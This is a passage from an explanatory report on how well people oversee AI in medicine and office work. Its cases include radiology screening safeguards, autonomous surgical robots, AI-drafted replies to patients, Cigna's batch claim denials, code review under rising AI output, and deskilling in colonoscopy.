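The loss would be serious for the women with those cancers. But a programme with too few radiologists might still save more lives if they spent the time on doubtful scans or on screening more women. The case for removing the check is much weaker where radiologists have time to spare or the AI is less reliable than it was in Germany.

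Vara built a monitoring system to catch a decline in performance. For each screening site, it tracks changes in the X-ray equipment, daily signs of how the AI is working, and the rates of recall and cancer detection. If these move outside set limits, the system automatically stops clearing scans at that site and sends them all to radiologists.

Unlike a human checker, this safeguard doesn't depend on a person staying alert. Its weakness is that the most important error, a missed cancer in a cleared scan, is also the slowest to appear and may go unnoticed for a year or more. Having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared scans would be of limited help because, at the rate in PRAIM, they would have to read about 7,700 to find one missed cancer.

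## How far have surgeons become supervisors of machines?

In most robotic surgery, the robot makes no decisions. A surgeon using the da Vinci, the best-known system, sits at a console and watches video from inside the patient. The robot's instruments copy the surgeon's hand movements, and its software filters out any tremor. In Healthcare in Europe's *AI in surgery*, Jörg-Peter Ritz, the president of a German surgical society, says many patients misunderstand what "robotic surgery" means. The surgeon at the console still makes the first judgment and sets the pace, as a surgeon with a scalpel does.

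### Levels of surgical autonomy

Researchers usually describe a surgical robot's independence on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Level | What the machine does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Copies the surgeon's movements | Makes every movement and decision |
| 1, robot assistance | Steadies or limits a movement, for instance by resisting a cut outside a planned area | Keeps continuous control |
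| 2, task autonomy | Carries out one task on command, such as a row of stitches | Chooses the task, starts it and can stop it |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes a plan and carries it out | Chooses or approves the plan and stands ready to take over |
| 4, high autonomy | Plans and performs the operation | Supervises |
| 5, full autonomy | Does everything | Has no role |

The da Vinci belongs at level 0, or at level 1 if its tremor filter counts as assistance. Some orthopaedic robots reach level 2 because they cut bone by themselves, following a plan the surgeon has approved. Bone is easier for a machine to work on than soft tissue because it keeps its shape and surgeons can clamp it in place.

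*The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) examines how responsibility changes as robots do more of the work. On the scale of surgical robot autonomy, role inversion begins at level 3, where the machine proposes and the surgeon approves. But the scale mainly describes who controls the instruments. If software marks where to cut before the surgeon has decided, the workflow is AI-first even at level 0, because the software makes the first judgement while the surgeon keeps the controls.

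### A robot that clips and cuts by itself

In *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a da Vinci robot carried out part of a gallbladder removal with no surgeon at the controls. To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon has to clip shut the two tubes leading to it and then cut them. The system, built by a team from Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere, did only this part, in 17 steps such as grabbing the gallbladder and placing the second clip on the left tube.

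SRT-H consists of two AI models. Every three seconds, a planning model processes the five most recent camera images and describes the next step in words. If it detects that something has gone wrong, it issues a correction instead, such as "move the left gripper closer." A second model turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that both models learned by imitation from about 17 hours of recordings of people operating on pig tissue. The operators sometimes set up a failure on purpose, such as a missed grasp, and then showed the robot how to recover.

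The team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), explains that recovery matters because every step has to succeed, so the chance of failure grows with the length of the procedure. If each of 17 steps independently worked 99% of the time, the whole sequence would work only 84% of the time (0.99 to the power of 17). In one trial, the robot was about to clip both tubes at once until the planning model redirected it to one.

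The robot completed all 17 steps on eight pig gallbladders it had not encountered before. That is impressive, but eight is a small sample. A system that fails in 30% of operations would still have about a 6% chance of completing eight without a failure. The gallbladders were also outside the body, so the robot did not have to deal with breathing or real bleeding. In a preliminary comparison, it moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41% longer.

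People still had to supply new clips or a different tool whenever the robot paused for them, which is normally a surgical nurse's job. Kim and colleagues describe the robot as having "step-level autonomy", which does not fit neatly into the scale. Nobody had to order each task, as someone must at level 2, but the robot followed a sequence it had learned and did not decide whether or how to operate on a patient.

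### What has reached patients

*Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that surgeons still controlled operations in hospitals in September 2026. That month, the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot announced European clearance for force feedback, which lets surgeons feel how hard the instruments are pressing. This gives surgeons more information, but they still make the decisions.

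AI also guides surgeons through a screen in the operating room, for example by colouring in an organ or showing where an instrument is. In a survey by Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues (2026), *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, surgeons liked the idea, especially for recognising anatomy, but few used it routinely. The designers of these tools assume that surgeons will oversee them critically. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper for the surgical society SAGES (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), warns that automation bias can prevent this, particularly when the AI's advice is plausible but wrong.

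Morais and colleagues tested 19 surgeons using 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder operations. The frames showed suggested incisions, some of them wrong, that imitated an AI's advice. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026) reports that the surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones.

The surgeons caught 39% of the errors and rejected 23% of the good advice. They made the right choice 65.4% of the time, which implies that about 160 of the roughly 230 suggestions were correct. Accepting every suggestion would therefore have been right 69% of the time. That comparison is harsh on the surgeons, because rejecting a good suggestion may only require a second look, whereas accepting a bad one could lead them to cut the bile duct.

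A still frame can show whether a surgeon will endorse a bad incision with the anatomy in view, but not whether the surgeon would go on to make the cut. In an operation, an unsure surgeon can move the camera, pull the tissue aside or cut a few millimetres and look again, and any of these might reveal the mistake. But with no bleeding and no team waiting, the surgeons may have been more careful than they would be at work. The acceptance rate also doesn't show how many of the 43 bad incisions they would have chosen without a suggestion.

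### When the AI shows the anatomy

Results look better where the AI marks the organs and leaves the incision to the surgeon. In *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, Ishibayashi, Inaki and colleagues (2026) showed 20 surgeons short clips from four stomach-cancer operations. The surgeons had each assisted at about 100 such operations, but half had led three or fewer. After each clip, they drew the incision they would make near the pancreas. They then watched the same clip with the pancreas and nearby blood vessels highlighted, and drew the incision again.

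Three experts who did not know which incisions involved AI scored them for safety. The odds of an unsafe incision were 75% lower with AI. For example, if 30% of the unaided incisions had been unsafe, about 10% of the AI-aided ones would have been. However, the AI-aided incision always came second, so some of the improvement may have come from having another try.

In a second experiment, each surgeon had AI for only three of six new cases, which avoided this problem. With AI, they identified an important artery 9.5 seconds sooner on average, though they always found the right one eventually, with or without it. The AI's outline of the artery overlapped with an expert's in only 28% of the area the two covered together, but a rough outline can still show a surgeon where to look. Neither experiment included deliberate errors in the AI's markings, so they don't show that surgeons would notice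 if it highlighted the wrong structure.

In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, Ryu, Kamada and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 150 surgeons to watch five recordings of real bowel operations with or without AI highlighting. In two recordings, the operating surgeon damaged a ureter, the tube that carries urine from the kidney. In a third, the surgeon damaged the pancreas, and the other two showed no injury. Viewers clicked when they thought an injury had occurred.

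| Injury | Recognised without AI | Recognised with AI | Recognised as it happened, without AI | Recognised as it happened, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ureter, routine operation | 22.7% | 40.0% | 5.3% | 20.0% |
| Ureter, difficult operation | 28.0% | 50.7% | 4.0% | 18.7% |
| Pancreas | 70.7% | 77.3% | 32.0% | 32.0% |

The AI clearly helped with the ureters, and viewers who had it raised no more false alarms in the two uneventful videos. But even with AI, about half or more of the surgeons missed each ureter injury. There was only one video of each kind of injury, so the results may not apply to other operations. (The company that makes the software employs one of the researchers.)

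The benefit came mainly from surgeons without an advanced certificate in keyhole surgery. Among the 53 who had one, the AI made no significant difference to results on any video. With AI, 19 of 27 certified surgeons recognised the pancreas injury (70.4%), compared with 22 of 26 without it (84.6%). Ryu and colleagues suggest that highlighting might distract experienced surgeons or disrupt how they usually search, but they call this speculative. The gap would have disappeared if four more surgeons in the AI group had recognised the injury. Certified surgeons did slightly better with AI on both ureter videos, so it is unclear from this study whether AI helps or hinders them.

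### Injuries reported with AI-equipped navigation

When software highlights a ureter, the surgeon can check the highlight against the tissue on the screen. Navigation software is harder to check, because it shows an instrument's position relative to structures the surgeon may not be able to see.

*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News, examined TruDi, a system that tracks surgeons' instruments inside the head during sinus operations. In 2021 its supplier Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the software would use machine learning. By then TruDi had been on sale for about three years, and America's Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. The FDA has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events.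 According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of the injury reports, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments.

These reports are unconfirmed, and the FDA warns that such reports can't establish a cause. Several may describe the same incident. The increase could also reflect wider use of the device, and it is impossible to calculate a rate without the number of operations. It is also unclear whether the machine learning was at fault. Acclarent said it identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points, which is a different task from tracking an instrument.

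One of the patients was Erin Ralph, who had a sinus operation in Fort Worth, Texas, in June 2022 and later suffered a stroke. In a lawsuit, Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, leading to an injury to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, and to a blood clot. Ralph's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he had no idea he was near the artery. Reuters could not see the records because they are under a protective order.

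A second patient, Donna Fernihough, had a stroke after the same surgeon operated using TruDi in May 2023. Her lawsuit alleges that Acclarent set a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says in court filings that it distributed the system but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any of the alleged injuries. Both cases were still open in February 2026. The surgeon had been a paid consultant to Acclarent. Because he performed both operations, the cases are weak evidence about how the device works for other surgeons.

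A clinical trial could have provided better evidence, but American rules don't require one for most AI-equipped devices. Manufacturers can instead point to similar devices already on the market, including ones without AI.

### Why it is harder to take over in surgery

Surgeons have less time during an operation to check an AI's finding than radiologists, who can return to the same image an hour later. The tissue moves, blood can hide it, and a cut is permanent. In Relias Media's *Ethical Problems When Using Artificial Intelligence Assistance During Surgery*, the law professor Sara Gerke gives the example of an AI that classifies tissue as benign or malignant mid-operation, when the surgeon has little time to assess its answer. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* adds that a probability shown to two decimal places can look more certain than the data justify.

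In an experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI, sometimes under time pressure. The AI improved their performance overall, but its wrong advice overturned correct judgements at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

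Taking over from a robot would be harder than rejecting its advice. The surgeon would have to notice the error, work out what the robot had already clipped or cut, and take the controls before it did more damage. In the videos that Ryu and colleagues used, the movements that caused each injury lasted between 10 and 18 seconds. Of the 75 surgeons who watched without AI, only four recognised the first ureter injury in that time, and only three recognised the second. The surgeons knew that some videos contained adverse events and had no other task while watching.

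The test probably underestimates what a supervising surgeon could do. The viewers saw isolated clips of two or three minutes and were told to click once an injury had happened, whereas a surgeon supervising a robot could stop it as soon as they suspected an injury was coming.

The robot could also stop by itself before any irreversible step. SRT-H already paused for people to load clips and change tools, and a surgeon could use those pauses to confirm that the clips were on the right tubes before allowing the cut. The decision would then be more like a radiologist's, with time to look properly. Planned pauses would not help if an artery started bleeding between them. The surgeon would have to take the controls at once and still be practised enough to use them.

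## Do people really review AI-written messages, claim decisions and code?

A desk worker who checks an AI's output can usually stop and look again, unlike a surgeon facing a bleeding artery. A doctor can reread a draft message, an insurer's reviewer can open the patient's file, and a programmer can run the code before approving it. Whether they do depends on how many items are waiting and what information their employer gives them.

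### Replies to patients

Many American patients write to their doctors through online portals, and AI now drafts some of the replies. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a simulation in which Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors notice mistakes in such drafts. Twenty primary-care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area each handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit and send. Four of the drafts contained a serious error.

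In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed, on average, two-thirds of the errors in AI-generated replies. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty replies without changing a word.

Editing a draft was poor evidence that a doctor had checked it. At least 13 doctors sent each faulty reply with the error still in it, but only seven to nine of them sent it unedited. At least four doctors per reply therefore edited the draft without correcting the error.

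The knowledge a doctor needed depended on the error. Anyone reading closely could spot the misspelt drug name in the draft. To correct outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, a doctor had to know that the guidance had changed. The other two drafts overlooked emergencies. One patient had signs of a possible blood clot. The other, a child, had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, but the draft treated the illness as a stomach bug. Everything in a reply about stomach viruses can be true, so the doctor had to go back to the original message and work out what was wrong with the child. Only five of the 20 doctors noticed this error.

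All the doctors had drafts, so nobody knows how many would have missed the same warning signs when writing from scratch. More than a fifth of the drafts contained a serious error, which may be far more than in normal use. But if errors are rarer in normal use, the research on rare targets suggests that doctors would catch an even smaller share of them.

Health workers leave most AI-drafted replies to patients unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 health workers in New York and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in real pilots nearly every draft needed editing before it was sent. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a small time saving, about 20 seconds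 a reply, in research at New York University. If 20 seconds is 7% of the response time, a reply takes nearly five minutes, which is long enough to read the patient's message properly.

Dartmouth researchers used 146,000 real conversations to compare AI replies with what doctors would write. The AI's replies were often too long, lacked follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, according to Shryock in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*.

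Doctors who discard four drafts in five are clearly using some judgment, but usage logs can't show whether the drafts that staff accepted were right. Staff can easily reject a draft for being long-winded but may miss an error in a plausible one, which is partly why the reply about a stomach bug was dangerous.

### Claims denied in batches

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, a system that the American health insurer Cigna had adopted more than a decade earlier. The software checked whether the test or treatment on each claim was one that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the software marked the claim for denial, and a company doctor signed off on the denials in batches. According to internal documents, Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, and its doctors spent an average of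 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign off on 50.

PxDx seems to have been a set of simple rules, because Cigna staff drew up the list and nothing in the investigation suggests that the software learned from data. In its answer to a later lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was even an "algorithm". The case is still relevant to AI because the software produced a result that a person then approved.

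An ordinary denial required a nurse and a doctor and could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without reviewing them. Approving denials in batches made them cheap. In 2014, the company estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would lead it to reject 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so patients would bear most of the cost of any mistakes.

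Cigna called the investigation "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody lost care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing giving both sides' positions, the company says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. It says its doctors saw the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and approved a denial only if they agreed with it.

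But the number of denials also limits how long a doctor can have spent on each one. According to a company scorecard that ProPublica saw, one doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if that doctor did nothing else for eight hours every weekday, each claim got less than ten seconds on average. That might be enough time to compare a code with a policy, but it isn't enough to read a medical record.

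Whether the codes were enough depends on the claim. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna denied the claim as not medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor reviewed his records and found it justified. The second Cigna doctor had also cited the records, so having the right information did not guarantee a sound decision.

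Nobody has published the share of PxDx denials that were wrong. Appeals are a poor guide to that share, because patients who didn't appeal may also have been wrongly denied.

### What the courts have decided so far

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, relying partly on a California law that allows only a licensed physician, or another professional competent to assess the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that it met the health plans' requirement for a doctor's decision because its doctors used the software. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd allowed some of the patients to pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duties under federal benefits law and competed unfairly under California law. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) quotes Drozd's reply to Cigna that the plan's wording does not allow an algorithm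 to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

The ruling allowed the patients to try to prove that Cigna's doctors had merely pushed a button, but it did not decide whether they had. Drozd dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California also found that three of the six patients could not sue over PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had stated that the company's records contained no PxDx denial letters for those three, and they had no evidence to the contrary.

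By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed a timetable under which they would still be arguing in March 2027 about whether the case can cover other patients.

Courts have let several similar cases against insurers proceed, but patients often struggle to prove that an algorithm handled their claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*. One case, over UnitedHealth's nH Predict algorithm, is continuing after a major challenge, and UnitedHealth has had to hand over internal information, as Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*. The insurance broker NFP reports that several state legislatures have considered rules on AI in coverage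 decisions.

### Code at a company that doubled its output

Programmers usually propose changes to shared software in a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the changes become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer called for completed pull requests per engineer to double within a year. Monthly submissions per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The researchers cautiously estimate that individual developers' use of AI multiplied their output by about 1.5. They could not tell how much AI contributed to the rest of the increase.

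| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI or other automated tool | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing grew to only 1.5 times. For every 100 earlier pull requests, there were now 310. Based on the percentages in the table, the number that received a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no other person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

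Reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient towards AI-written code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and found that people were about as likely to review the AI-written ones and wrote about 9% more comments on them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. The review rate fell below 30% among "fleet operators", who had the heaviest signs of automation. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so their existing habits explain some of the difference.

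AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from a person's first review to completion. That interval includes hours when nobody was looking at the code, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. Neither study measured how many errors reviewers caught. To catch an error, a reviewer often has to know what the change is for and what else depends on it, because code can run without failing and still do the wrong thing.

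Much of the extra code never becomes a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Those who adopted every generation of AI tools produced about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and their releases by only 30%.

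Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines AI output with human effort. How easily one can replace the other is the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25, where zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions. For a single stage that gives both equal weight, that value implies

output = (0.5 × A⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

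where A is the AI's output and H is human effort, and both start at 1. If H stays the same, doubling A raises the stage's output by 21%. Multiplying A by ten raises it by 26%, which is about as far as it can go. An employer who wants more than that has to add human effort or stop requiring it.

Review is one of the human stages in this model. If reviewers had approved everything instantly, fewer of the gains would probably have disappeared after the writing stage. But the data don't separate review from other work, like preparing a launch, and they include only indirect signs of quality, such as ratings and downloads.

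### Do reversals measure the quality of review?

At the company that doubled its output, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, though the number of reversals rose. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer made 1.4 times as many reversals and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, but we can infer much less from it about the reviewers.

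A reversal happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Repairs did become more common, with bug fixes per developer rising to 2.6 times their earlier level. This was a larger increase than for pull requests as a whole, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the bugs were in old code or new. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to make a bug fix than to add a new feature, but the data did not show whether a fix was to the same code.

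Even a complete count of the faults that get past review would depend on both the quality of the writing and the quality of the reviewing. Suppose 10% of changes contain a fault and reviewers catch half of them, so 5% of changes go out with a fault. If AI then reduces faults to 6% of changes and reviewers catch only one in six, 5% still go out with a fault, even though reviewing has become much worse.

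Automated reviewers may also be catching faults that people no longer look for. They wrote about half of all review comments at the company, which eventually began approving some changes without waiting for a person. Researchers have only begun to test such tools, so it is unclear how much protection they give. An AI reviewer will add little if it tends to miss the same faults as the AI that wrote the code, just as a second radiologist adds little on scans that both find hard.

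Letting some code through without human review may still be sensible. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes need no human approval and track the code that people no longer review. This is more honest than asking a person to approve more changes than they can read, and it leaves reviewers more time for changes where a mistake would be serious.

### How to recognise a rubber stamp

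Cigna has a point when it argues that a doctor can rely on a policy that experts have worked out. If the policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, a doctor who knows it may need just a few seconds to see that a claim doesn't qualify. A programmer may approve a three-line change without comment after discussing it with a colleague that morning. Both reviews are quick, but the reviewers have the facts needed to spot a mistake and would object if they found one. A rubber stamp is an approval the person would have given whatever the output contained.

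Records of time and volume can rule out a careful review, as they do for the doctor with 121,000 denials, but they can't prove that one took place. It also helps to know what the reviewer opened, because a doctor can catch a misspelt drug name from the draft alone but needs to read the patient's message to recognise ketoacidosis. If the system records that a reviewer never opened the message, the patient's file or the changed code, the reviewer gave approval without the information needed to catch errors that only that material could reveal.

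Employers should also keep the AI's original output alongside the final version, so they can see what the reviewer changed. The number of changes alone doesn't show how careful the reviewer was, but a second, more thorough review of a random sample can.

Suppose software marks 10,000 claims for denial, and a doctor overrules it on 100 of them. Independent doctors with access to the full files find that 80 of those 100 decisions were right. They also re-examine 500 of the remaining 9,900 denials, without knowing what the first doctor decided, and find 25 mistakes, or 5%. At that rate, the 9,900 denials include about 495 mistakes, so the software made about 575 mistakes and the first doctor caught 80 of them, or 14%. The first doctor also wrongly overruled 20 of the software's roughly 9,425 correct denials, or 0.2%. If the second review had found no mistakes among the 500 denials, the first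 doctor's speed would have been much less worrying.

A sample like this is also harder to game than a log, because reviewers do well on the second review only if they get the decisions right. When an employer counts opened files, a reviewer can open them without reading, much as Bainbridge's plant operators could fill in their logs without paying attention.

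## Do experienced workers lose skill when the AI leads?

People who check an AI's work rely on knowledge they gained by doing that work themselves, often for years before the AI arrived. A doctor who has forgotten the signs of ketoacidosis can't make up for it by reading a draft carefully. Bainbridge expected this knowledge to fade in people who only watched a machine. How far it fades depends on the kind of skill and on how much of the work the person still does.

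### Which skills fade first

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled studies in which people learned a task and then stopped practising it. After more than a year, their performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations on average, so a typical person would do worse than about 92% of people who had just finished training. Physical skills lasted better than cognitive ones, and people kept their speed better than their accuracy. Someone with 20 years' experience would probably lose less, because continuing to practise long after first getting a task right slows forgetting.

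A person who checks an AI's work still sees cases all day, but no longer has to produce the answers. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had students either reread a short text or try to recall it from memory. Five minutes later, the students who had reread it remembered slightly more. After a week, they remembered 42% of it, compared with 56% for those who had practised recalling it. Remembering a text is much simpler than reading a scan, but the result suggests why approving finished reports may be poor practice for a radiologist who needs to write them.

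Macnamara and colleagues (2024) argue that good results with an AI can also hide a decline in the user's skill, even from the user. The decline shows only when the AI is off or wrong.

### Airline pilots and accountants

Two older cases involve automation without modern AI. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much automation they could use. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of flying by hand, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step in the route and recognising that an instrument had failed.

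Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these cognitive tasks. This may mean supervising attentively helps preserve skill, although pilots who found the tasks easy may simply have been more attentive people. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot's skills at one point in their career, so the study can't show how much skill any of them had lost.

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) concluded that hand-flying skills also erode in long-haul pilots, who make few landings. The two findings are compatible, because a pilot can lose measurable skill and still land safely.

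The accountants' case is closer to office work with AI. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied a firm that stopped using an automated accounting system. According to Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the accountants had used the system continuously for more than a decade and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks by the time it was gone. Rinta-Kahila's team later argued, in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, that neither workers nor managers may notice such a loss while the software is running.

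This case covers one firm, and nobody had tested the accountants before the system arrived. Some of what looked like forgetting may have been unfamiliarity with new procedures. But the system was withdrawn completely after a long period of use, which is when lost skill should be easiest to see. No one has published a comparable case for modern AI.

### What happened in four Polish clinics

The best-known evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy. A doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the patient's bowel to find and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems analyse the video live and draw a box around anything that resembles a growth. The workflow is only partly AI-first, because the doctor controls the camera and may spot a growth before the box appears.

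The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using such a system in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on or off according to the date. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. The researchers compared the endoscopists' results in the three months before the AI was introduced with those in the three months after, excluding the first 100 examinations at each centre, when people were still getting used to it.

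| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | None | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After | Off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After | On | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

The main comparison is between the first two rows, which cover 1,443 colonoscopies without AI. Detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. Detection fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved.

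The endoscopists found the most dangerous growths about as often in both periods. The number of advanced adenomas per examination was almost identical, and they found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a change, but they suggest that any extra misses were mostly less advanced adenomas.

### Did the endoscopists lose skill?

The third row of the table gives some reason to doubt that lost skill explains the fall. An earlier randomised trial found that this AI raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If nothing else had changed in Poland, detection with the AI on should have been around 34%. It was 25.3%, which is lower than the endoscopists' rate without AI a few months earlier, though the difference between those two rates could be due to chance.

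One explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. If the AI raised detection by 20%, endoscopists who had lost no skill would have found adenomas in about 21% of those patients without it, close to the 22.4% they actually found. The other explanation is that relying on the AI made the endoscopists less thorough whether it was on or off. The Polish data can't show which explanation is right. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison group may already have been doing worse after using it.

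There are good reasons to suspect that the mix of patients changed. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of eligible examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, even without the 100 excluded at each centre. The doctors may have been seeing different people, though they were not necessarily busier, since they had stopped screening. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination.

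In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) appraises the study and thinks some differences between the patients probably remained after the adjustment. She also notes that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel most closely. If the doctors withdrew it faster in the second period, they would have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill at recognising them.

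Chance may also have played a part. The centre with the highest initial detection rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, about 12 percentage points. An unusually good three months is often followed by a more ordinary three, although this would not easily explain why all four centres got worse. The five women among the 19 endoscopists account for about two-thirds of the overall fall. Their detection rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's went from 25.2% to 22.4%. With so few people, this difference may be due more to particular doctors or clinics than to sex.

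Even if the AI caused the whole fall, lack of practice probably doesn't explain it. The endoscopists each did about 42 of the study's unaided examinations on average in the first period and 34 in the second. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like while still doing almost as many examinations without help.

Reduced attention is more plausible. A doctor used to seeing a box around each growth may search less actively when no boxes appear. In an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy images when they had AI. The experiment measured this effect during AI use, so it doesn't show that the habit persists when the AI is absent. Budzyń and colleagues' own explanation is that doctors may become less motivated, less focused and less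 responsible, which also fits reduced attention better than lost ability.

A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient whether the doctor was inattentive or unskilled, but the clinic needs to know which, because a doctor could regain attention simply by making an effort but would need retraining to regain skill. Researchers could separate the two by testing the same doctors before and after months of AI use, asking them to classify growths already pointed out in recorded examinations. If a doctor classifies the growths as well as before but finds fewer in practice, the problem is with searching.

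### What later studies found

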